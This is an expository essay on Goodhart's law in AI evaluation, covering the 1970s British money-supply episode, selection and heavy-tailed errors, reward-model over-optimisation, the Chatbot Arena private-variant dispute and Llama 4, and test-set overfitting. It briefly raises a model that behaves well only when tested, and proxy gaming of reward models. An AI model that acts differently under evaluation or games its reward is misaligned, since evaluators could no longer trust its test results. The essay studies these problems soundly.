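# Why statistical regularities in AI behaviour break down when they are used for control

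## What Goodhart claimed, and what counts as a collapse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to steer events. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, while advising the Bank of England, to describe what had happened to the link between the money supply and the rest of the economy. Writers on education, management and public policy later adopted it. It is now often cited in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies, customers and governments base decisions on measurements such as test scores or the amount of computation used to train a model. These measurements are useful because they have correlated with something people care about more, and Goodhart's observation gives a reason to doubt that the correlation will last once decisions depend on the measurements.

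### The British monetary episode

In the late 1960s, economists in Britain disagreed about whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Monetarists, the followers of Milton Friedman, thought it was. Most economists at the Bank of England thought money mattered less and favoured using taxes and public spending to stabilise the economy. The Bank asked Goodhart to examine the British data. Goodhart (1997) recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* that the 1970 results pointed to a fairly stable relationship for two definitions of money, M1 and M3. M1, or narrow money, is roughly cash and current accounts, and M3, or broad money, adds interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred M3 as its main gauge, largely because it could trace changes in M3 to bank lending.

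The Bank also used the finding to argue for a reform. British banks had been subject to official ceilings on their lending, with short breaks, since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could use interest rates instead of ceilings to control the money supply. The reform, *Competition and Credit Control*, took effect in September 1971. It removed the ceilings and ended the cartel through which the large banks had fixed their rates. By December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy, broad money had grown by 72 per cent, according to Needham (2014).

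Fast growth does not by itself show that a relationship has failed, since money grows in any boom. The test is whether it grew by more than incomes, prices and interest rates would lead one to expect. Graham Hacche of the Bank's Economic Section ran that test, and Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), started from an equation of this form:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

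Here M* is the amount of money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate. Hacche set a₂ to 1, so that when prices double, people want to hold twice as much money. Each quarter, actual holdings close part of the gap to M*, a little over a third for M3. He fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and then predicted the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight of them the error was larger than two standard errors, which should happen by chance about one time in twenty. For companies' holdings of M3 alone, the error in the third quarter of 1973 exceeded 11 per cent.

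The M1 equation missed by more than two standard errors only twice. Its standard error was larger, at 1.35 per cent against 0.95 for M3, so a miss had to be bigger to count, but the contrast with M3 is still large.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, attributed the failure to a variable that no equation had included, the gap between the rate a company pays on loans and the rate it earns on deposits. A company with both a bank deposit and an unused overdraft can pay a bill from either, and its choice depends on this gap. The cartel had held the gap constant for as long as the data ran, so nobody could estimate its effect. After the reform, the banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates while keeping loan rates down, and at times the gap turned negative. A well-placed firm could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money in another and keep the difference.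 Each such round trip (the "merry-go-round") added to M3 without any goods changing hands. The Bank made the problem worse when it called for special deposits to reduce the banks' funds, because this narrowed the gap further. Hacche's figures fit this account, because M3 became easier to explain once he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a form of large deposit for which the banks had begun to compete.

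An official study of six months in 1973 attributed to the merry-go-round perhaps a third of the amount by which forecasts had fallen short, and found that credit was also growing faster than expected for ordinary reasons. Critics at the time blamed lax policy more than any failed equation. M3 also kept some value as a signal. It surged before inflation, which peaked at over 25 per cent, and most British monetarists concluded that broad money had been the right thing to watch.

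It is also hard to say how far M3's official status contributed. M3 contained the deposits for which the banks were competing, so the reform would have disturbed it whichever aggregate the Bank followed. In February 1971 Goodhart advised his colleagues to concentrate on M1 because M3 would mislead them after the reform. Among the obstacles he listed was that M3 was "hallowed as the 'official index'". The Bank kept to M3. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, later made the general point that the link between money and income was a correlation that depended on how financial markets behaved and could change if those markets changed. A *structural relationship*, by contrast, stays the same when the policy or the incentive changes.

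### From a regularity to a slogan

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart offered a comparison between countries. He writes in a retrospective note, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that central banks had tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the most stable record so far, and that the chosen aggregates then broke down worst. This led him to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He calls the remark a throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation". However, an aggregate chosen for its excellent record probably owes part of that record to luck, so some decline would follow even if nobody used it to control anything.

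In his memoir, Goodhart gives a blunter version of the claim, in which a regularity that a government relies on for control "will collapse". A single regularity that survived heavy use would refute this version, whereas the milder one leaves open how often regularities collapse and how far.

Most people know the idea from a sentence the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern 1997, *'Improving ratings'*). Her version is easier to remember, but it leaves out the quantity the measure was supposed to track, and Goodhart's sentence was about the relationship between the two. It also omits his qualifier "tend".

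Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that this loss has turned a technical point into a general complaint about targets. A thermostat both measures the temperature of a room and aims at it, and temperature does not become a worse measure of warmth as a result. In a campaign to wipe out smallpox, the number of infections is a very good measure of success, because infections are the thing the campaign exists to end. Goodhart's trouble arose because the Bank steered by something it believed to be related to its real concern. On this reading the law is about proxies for the hidden states of complicated systems, and its practical advice is to aim at the thing itself wherever possible. (Davies names the aggregate as M0, the monetary base. Goodhart's own accounts show that it was M3, but the argument does not depend on this.)

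Davies's distinction holds up well, though it is a matter of degree. Health officials count reported infections, and a district under orders to lower that number can report fewer infections than it has. Davies accepts that this kind of gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described, and that aiming at the right thing does not guarantee success.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with gaming than Goodhart was, and he has a good claim to have come first. He presented a version of Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" will act on the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's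 sentence does not mention this distortion of the process. If a school teaches only what the examination covers, its results become less informative, and its teaching may also get worse. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two men as having noticed the problem independently, with Campbell noticing it first.

### The terms

The British case illustrates most of the vocabulary. A *regularity* is a stable relationship between two measured quantities, such as M3 and incomes. The *goal* is what the person using a measure cares about, and it usually can't be observed directly. The Bank's goal concerned inflation in the years ahead. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal because the two have been correlated, as the Bank used M3. A proxy becomes a *target* when people attach rewards, training, selection or legal duties to it. *Control* means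 using a regularity to steer a system or make decisions about it, rather than only observing it. A barometer can help predict a storm but can't be used to prevent one, because holding its needle in place doesn't change the weather.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours higher values of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model it simply in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let s be a possible state of a system, such as an economy or one of many AI models that a company might release. Each state has a value on the goal, G(s), and a value on the proxy, M(s). The person in charge cannot see G, so they set a cut-off c and accept only states for which M(s) ≥ c. A higher cut-off means more pressure. Rewards and training can also apply pressure, by producing new states with a high M. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation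 makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

### Three outcomes

"Collapse" covers results that call for quite different responses. Five imaginary AI models can illustrate this. Each model's ability is the percentage of real work tasks that it would complete. Ability is the goal, but nobody can see it directly. The proxy is the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. At the start, each model's score equals its ability. The table shows two ways this might change.

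| Model | Ability and score at the start | Score inflation: ability | Score inflation: score | Weakened association: ability | Weakened association: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 52 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 62 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 72 | 60 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 82 | 70 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 82 | 92 | 80 | 75 |

*Score inflation* means that the proxy rises by more than the goal does. In the example, every developer prepares its model for the benchmark to the same extent, which raises each model's ability by 2 points and its score by 12. The models stay in the same order and score still correlates perfectly with ability, so a customer who wants the best model will still pick E. But a rule that admits any model with a score of at least 70 now admits C, whose ability is 62, and a forecaster who treats the 12-point rise as a gain in ability overestimates the improvement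 by a factor of six.

*Weakened association* means that the proxy no longer ranks systems by the goal as well as it did. Suppose that some developers prepare for the benchmark much more than others, and that the organisers rescale the results to keep the average at 60. The average score is then not inflated and ability has not changed, but the correlation between score and ability has dropped from 1 to about 0.57. The benchmark now ranks the better model higher in only seven of the ten pairs. A customer choosing between A and D by score would pick A, although its ability is 30 points lower.

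*Harm to the goal* means that further increases in the proxy make the goal worse. Suppose a developer trains a model to raise its score and saves four copies along the way. The copies score 60, 70, 80 and 90, but their abilities are 60, 66, 64 and 55. Training up to the second copy improved the model's ability, though by less than its score. Training after that reduced its ability, and the copy with the highest score is less able than the model the developer began with.

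These outcomes can occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A correlation across models does not reveal inflation that raises all their scores equally, and the average gap between score and ability does not show whether their ranking has changed. Detecting harm requires measuring the goal, or a much better proxy for it, at several levels of pressure. Hacche's result is closest to score inflation, because M3 rose by more than incomes and prices warranted. Campbell's warning about distorted processes concerns harm. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence means that the measure will become less informative, without specifying by how much. That might be through inflation or weakened association.

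### The regularities at stake in AI

The regularity people rely on most in AI is that models with higher test scores tend to be more capable. For instance, models that do better on a set of programming problems have generally been more useful to programmers. A company that uses the score to choose which model to release is already using this regularity for control, and a company that trains a model to raise the score puts more pressure on the regularity.

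Benchmark scores also correlate with each other, so a model's result on one benchmark helps to predict its result on another. This correlation is useful to researchers because they can observe both scores. If developers have worked hard to raise their scores on one test and ignored a similar one, a gap that opens between the two is evidence of score inflation, even though nobody has observed ability itself.

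Another regularity connects training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, with what the model can do. Developers use it to plan, forecasters use it to make predictions, and legislators use it when they write a *compute threshold* into law, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Unlike a benchmark score, compute is an input to training, so a developer who wants to report less of it has to find another way to reach the same capability.

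Safety decisions depend on how a model's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour in use. An evaluator who sees a model refuse dangerous requests in a test expects it to refuse the same requests from the public. The evaluator wants to know how the model acts in situations they never see, and the most serious mistakes would come from a model that behaves well only when tested.

### Four ways for a relationship to fail

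Inflation, weakened association and harm are results. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the causes into four classes:

- In the *regressional* class, someone who selects for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, so that the goal usually turns out lower than the proxy suggested.
- In the *extremal* class, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, much as the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere.
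- In the *causal* class, the action of the person in charge breaks the link, as when someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind.
- In the *adversarial* class, other people or systems with goals of their own cause the failure, as in the story (possibly only a story) that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

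Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these often occur together, and the British episode shows how. The Bank itself broke the old link when it ended the cartel, which puts that failure in the causal class. The banks then bid for deposits to gain market share, which was not the Bank's goal. That is adversarial in this broad sense, even though no bank was trying to deceive anyone about M3. And if central banks in several countries had chosen their aggregates for an unusually good record, part of the later disappointment was regressional. We can't tell from a single failed equation how much each of these contributed. Separating them requires a comparison in which one cause is present and the others are not, which is far easier to arrange with AI models than with national economies.

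## Selecting the highest scores also selects their errors

A proxy can lose much of its value under selection even when nobody games it and nothing else in the system changes. This is the regressional class of failure, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. A company that keeps the AI models with the highest scores also keeps some that scored well only because the questions happened to suit them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this class the most fundamental of their four because no imperfect measure can avoid it.

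### How far a high score overstates the goal

Start with a proxy that equals the goal plus an error:

M = G + e

Suppose a model's score M is the sum of its ability G and an error e, where the error averages zero across all models and is independent of ability. A selector accepts every model with M ≥ c. Among models with ability g, it accepts those with an error of at least c − g. Excluding the lower errors raises the average of the rest, so the accepted models with this ability have a positive average error. The same is true at every level of ability where the cut-off excludes some models. The accepted models' average ability is therefore lower than their average score, whatever the distributions of ability and error.

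Normal distributions give the size of the gap. If ability has mean μ and variance σ_G², and the error has variance σ_e², the expected ability of a model with score m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + r(m − μ), where r = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

The slope r, called the *shrinkage factor*, is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of scores. The covariance equals σ_G², the variance of ability, because the error is independent of ability. So r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability, and it equals the square of the correlation between ability and score.

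For example, let ability average 50 points with a standard deviation of 8, and let the error have a standard deviation of 6. Scores then have a standard deviation of 10, since 64 + 36 = 100. The correlation between score and ability is 0.8, and r is 0.64. A model that scores 70 has an expected ability of 50 + 0.64 × 20 = 62.8, and the other 7.2 points are error on average.

### Selection alone weakens the correlation

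The scores of the top 10 per cent of models lie closer together than the scores of all models, but each score predicts ability no more precisely than before. In the example, models with the same score still differ in ability with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. That uncertainty matters more when the scores themselves are close, so the correlation falls. The effect is known as *range restriction*. If ρ is the correlation over all models and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that of all models, the correlation within the group is

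ρ_s = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For normal scores, the top 10 per cent begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and u is 0.411. With ρ = 0.8, the numerator is 0.329. The denominator is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.169, which is 0.684. The correlation within the group is therefore 0.48.

| Models kept | Average score | Average ability | Correlation of score and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
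| All | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.80 |
| Top 50% | 58.0 | 55.1 | 0.63 |
| Top 10% | 67.6 | 61.2 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 76.7 | 67.1 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 83.7 | 71.5 | 0.33 |

No developer in this example has cheated or adapted to the test, but a researcher who looked only at the leading models could mistake the low correlation for a sign of gaming. Where a better measure of ability exists, the slope is a safer check than the correlation, because an extra point of score predicts an extra 0.64 points of ability in every row of the table. The selector also has no reason to stop raising the cut-off early, because average ability rises with it, although the gap between score and ability widens from 2.9 points in the top half to 12.1 in the top thousandth.

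### Why the tails matter

These fairly reassuring results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, larger values become rarer only slowly. In a power law, the standard example, each doubling of a threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens for several pairs of distributions as the selector keeps an ever smaller top fraction. All the cases below assume that the error is independent of the goal.

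| Goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero, very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law, heavier tail than the error | Power law | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

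When errors are exponentially distributed, raising the cut-off beyond a certain point reduces every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion. The mix of candidates that pass stays the same, so further selection doesn't improve it.

A power-law error does more damage. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is proportional to x to the power −2.5. At a cut-off of 2, a candidate with a goal value of 1 is about 5.7 times as likely to pass as a candidate with a value of 0. At a cut-off of 100, it is only about 2.5 per cent more likely to pass, because both candidates need an enormous error. As the cut-off rises, the selected candidates therefore end up no better than average.

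Heavy-tailed errors can make a huge difference in practice. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the distributions are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb implies that the score stays informative until the selector keeps roughly one candidate in 50 billion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, they advise keeping at least the top 14 per cent at the same correlation, and at least the top 49 per cent at a correlation of 0.9. Their rule for heavy-tailed errors is only a rough guide. In one of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the rule would predict harm from about one candidate in 256, but the harm begins at about one in four million.

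*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts such outcomes by what happens to the goal. In the *benign* case, the correlation vanishes but the goal still goes to its maximum, as with two normal distributions. In the *weak* case, the expected goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the labels differently. They call the bounded goal with a power-law error strong because the correlation turns negative, while the later paper classes it as weak because the goal only returns to its average. Under either label, raising the cut-off eventually harms the goal.

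Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. If the two are normal with covariance k, the shrinkage factor becomes (σ_G² + k) / (σ_G² + σ_e² + 2k). In the running example, a covariance of 20 lowers it from 0.64 to 0.60, and a covariance of −20 raises it to 0.73. The outcome stays benign provided the goal varies more than the error. They then construct a strong case by giving the worst candidates the largest errors. In this case the goal falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises, and it falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail. In an even worse example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected goal falls without limit although the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which candidates have the large errors, as well as the shape of the tails.

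Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these theorems to general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down human preferences exactly, so nobody can know the tail of the error distribution in advance, and the error can grow in any respect that the training objective leaves out. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

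They concede that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, but their conclusion goes further than the theorems allow. They hold that avoiding the strong case requires an error with a thinner tail than the goal, but two normal distributions have tails of the same kind and give a benign result. An exponential error has a heavier tail than a bounded goal, yet it makes further selection useless rather than harmful. The number of ways an error could grow also doesn't show how often large errors occur among the models that training produces. They argue for caution mainly because the tails are unknown, and measurements could reduce that uncertainty.

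Few such measurements exist. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined *reward models*, which predict human preferences and provide the score that another model is trained to raise. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving the trained model too far from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is light-tailed, the best-performing models can become arbitrarily useful as this penalty is relaxed. If the error is heavy-tailed, some models can receive arbitrarily high reward yet be no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in other fields.

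El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how easily a user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, the same as in the table of selected models above. But the setting with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, whereas the best available setting scored 56,539. They say this toy example is not compelling evidence about practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications as future work.

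Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100, so their errors cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but a rare large error can have a similar effect. Suppose that, among the earlier models with an average ability of 50, a scoring fault gives one in fifty, at random, an extra 30 points. The models that score at least 65 then have an average ability of 59.9. Raising the cut-off to 80 lowers this average to 57.0, because about 88 per cent of the models above 80 have the fault. For most benchmarks, what matters in practice is how often errors of this size occur.

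### Picking the best of several variants

A developer often has several candidate versions of a new model. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, it also selects for error. Suppose ten versions are equally able and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above their true level. The figure is 0.56 for two versions, about 2.0 for 27 and about 2.25 for 50, so most of the increase comes from the first few versions. If the versions also differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real, and the shrinkage factor gives the size of that part.

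This arithmetic was the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one in its favour, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52 per cent of the votes.

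*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that some providers had privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they chose. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, and a further 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for vision. They identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who had built them, so they may have attributed some variants wrongly. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

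To measure the effect, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked strong in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also includes a simulation, but reports its result inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right, because the expected maximum rises with the number of attempts.

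LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depends on a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It also said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model was a benefit.

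A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. Between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. Noise alone would therefore raise the top score among 27 equally good variants by about 22 points after 1,000 votes each, or 13 after 3,000. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the gain would be 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. The calculation ignores ties, which reduce the noise. A gain of this size matters little to a user choosing a model, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. The overlapping intervals don't undermine Singh and colleagues' argument either, because a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from the noise in them.

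Singh and colleagues also criticised the leaderboard on grounds other than selection. They estimated that proprietary models had received 61.4 per cent of the data from the comparisons, and tested how much training on such data could help. A small model trained without it won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. When 70 per cent of its training examples came from the Arena, it won 49.9 per cent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set with an AI judge and so cannot show gains on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also found that the operators had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters. This can distort rankings when the mix of prompts changes over time, because the retired models' scores still reflect the old mix.

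### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second overall and fifth after LMArena adjusted for style features such as length and formatting. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the publicly released version to its leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

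Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not disclosed that the results did not apply to the downloadable model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

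Meta's private tests probably added some selected noise to the score, but noise is unlikely to explain most of a thirty-place fall. In Cohere's trial, a 38-point difference covered only nine places, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points by chance. Leaderboards differ in how closely models' scores are spaced, but a drop this large suggests that voters preferred the customised version's answers. Most of the error therefore came from attributing one model's score to another.

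### Repairs and their limits

Shrinking each score towards the average is the easiest correction, but it requires an estimate of r. Repeated tests of the same model, such as Cohere's two identical entries, reveal the random part of the error but not an error that recurs every time, such as a preference among voters for long answers. If all the scores are equally precise, shrinkage corrects the estimate of the winner's ability but leaves the ranking unchanged. A single shrinkage factor also works badly when rare large errors account for most of the top scores. In the example of the scoring fault, a score above 80 deserves much more suspicion than a score of 70.

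A fresh test of the winner removes the selected noise, even if r is unknown. The new errors did not influence the choice, so on average the new score equals the true level plus any recurring error. For ten equal variants with 1,000 votes each, the winner's expected lead of about 17 points disappears if only new votes count. If the old votes stay in the total, another 1,000 votes only halve the lead. The test needs new questions, because using the same ones repeatedly causes a separate problem. The developer must also be unable to withdraw after a disappointing result, because withdrawing would reintroduce selection.

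LMArena has adopted part of this repair. In its reply, it proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. The policy LMArena published in September 2025 dropped the ten-model condition. It marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, without giving a number. The April 2026 rules of Arena, as LMArena is now called, keep this provision and forbid stopping the testing of a public model once it has begun. They also require the developer of a model that joins the leaderboard shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which directly addresses what went wrong with Llama 4.

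Singh and colleagues also asked the operators to publish the score of every variant and to limit the number a provider can test at once, for instance to three. The 2026 rules still let providers test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Publishing every score would let outsiders estimate how much of a winner's lead is luck. Knowing only the number of variants would not be enough, because deducting the full gain expected from noise would penalise a developer whose variants really did differ in ability. Disclosure would still cover only the variants that reach the leaderboard, and a developer can first choose among dozens of others using private tests that resemble it.

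## What repeated use does to a public test set

A developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts a model using the same questions learns something from every score. If an adjustment happens to suit those questions, the score rises and the developer keeps it, whether or not it would help with other questions. *Adaptive overfitting* is the resulting gap between the model's performance on the test set and on new questions of the same kind. This gap can grow much larger than the gain from picking the best of several finished models, because the developer can combine information from many scores. It can occur even if the developer never sees the answers.

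### How much the scores can reveal

Let n be the number of test questions and k the number of models. Suppose first that the developers finish all k models before anyone sees a score. The chance that at least one of the k scores differs from that model's true accuracy by more than ε is then at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

To keep this chance small, ε must be on the order of √(log k / n). With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, that is about 0.03, or three percentage points. A million models would raise it only to about 0.04, because ε depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

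This bound no longer holds when the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that the error can then be of the order of √(k/n), which is about 0.3 for the same numbers. Their proof uses a test of yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and an attacker who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The attacker submits k lists of random answers and sees the score of each.
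2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored at least 50 per cent.
3. For each question, the attacker's final list gives the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Both formulas leave out constants, but the attack is simple enough to calculate directly. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the final list scores about 57 per cent, although it would score 50 per cent on new questions. The best single list scores about 51.6 per cent. With 10,000 lists, the final list scores about 71 per cent and the best single list 51.9 per cent.

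### What happened to real test sets

Few developers submit random answers, so these formulas don't show how much overfitting to expect in practice. The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform that hosts prediction contests. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers for the whole set but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private scores decide the winner. Competitors can't adapt to a score they haven't seen, so the difference between the two scores is an estimate of adaptive overfitting.

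*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compares public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 29 of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was within about two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Of the five contests with larger differences, one had a split that was not properly random, three had very small test sets, and one had a test set of brain recordings from only seven people.

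The researchers also looked at the top tenth of submissions, where they expected the most overfitting. In the four contests with the most submissions (the largest had 35,247), the public and private scores of these top submissions differed by about one point in two contests, one of which had higher private scores, and by almost nothing in the other two. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than random splitting should produce, especially among the top submissions, but with such large test sets it detects differences too small to matter.

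Kaggle awards prizes based on private scores, so competitors gain nothing by overfitting to the public part of the test set. A company that advertises its public score does have an incentive to overfit. The study is therefore good evidence that accidental overfitting is small, but weaker evidence about developers who want a high public score for its own sake.

Research on image recognition had no such safeguard. For about a decade, researchers competed on two public test sets, ImageNet, in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images and ten categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new versions of both. Following the original instructions, they collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources (the photo-sharing site Flickr in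 the case of ImageNet), then ran existing models on them.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, a loss that the researchers equate with about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, though. Of the 15 results in the paper's main comparison, none moved by more than three places. A straight line described the relationship between old and new accuracy well:

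- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

In both cases, an extra point on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new test. If later models had owed their higher scores to overfitting, it would have corresponded to less than one.

Recht and colleagues trace most of the drop to the choice of images. At least ten paid workers judged whether each candidate photograph belonged in its category, and the researchers used those judgments to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

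| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match acceptance rates in the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data collection thus changed the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the least and most accurate of the neural networks that followed AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the field's rapid progress.

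To illustrate how scores can fall while the order holds, Recht and colleagues suppose that each model has a skill s and that the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model's expected accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Take σ = 1 and two models with skills of 2 and 1. At an average difficulty of 0 they score 92 and 76 per cent, and at 0.5 they score 86 and 64. The harder test lowers both scores and keeps the order, and the better model loses fewer points.

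A harder test would therefore produce a slope above 1 anyway, so the slope doesn't rule out a little overfitting. If AlexNet's fall from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent reflects only the extra difficulty of the new images, the same formula predicts 73.7 per cent for the best model, which scored 72.2. The 1.5-point gap could come from overfitting or anything else the formula omits. Recht and colleagues also concede that they could not have detected overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

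The rebuilt test still used ImageNet's categories, and the models had all learned from ImageNet's training images. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) removed both connections in *ImageNot*. They chose 1,000 unrelated categories and had software use captions to pick 1,000 images for each from a huge web crawl, with no human checking. They then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet to much more recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new images with the same tuning budget. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

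This is a demanding test of whether the ranking depends on the dataset, but landmark designs spanning more than a decade are easier to rank than close rivals from the same year. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention earlier research in which ImageNet rankings carried over less well to some small, older datasets, although the correlation was still strong.

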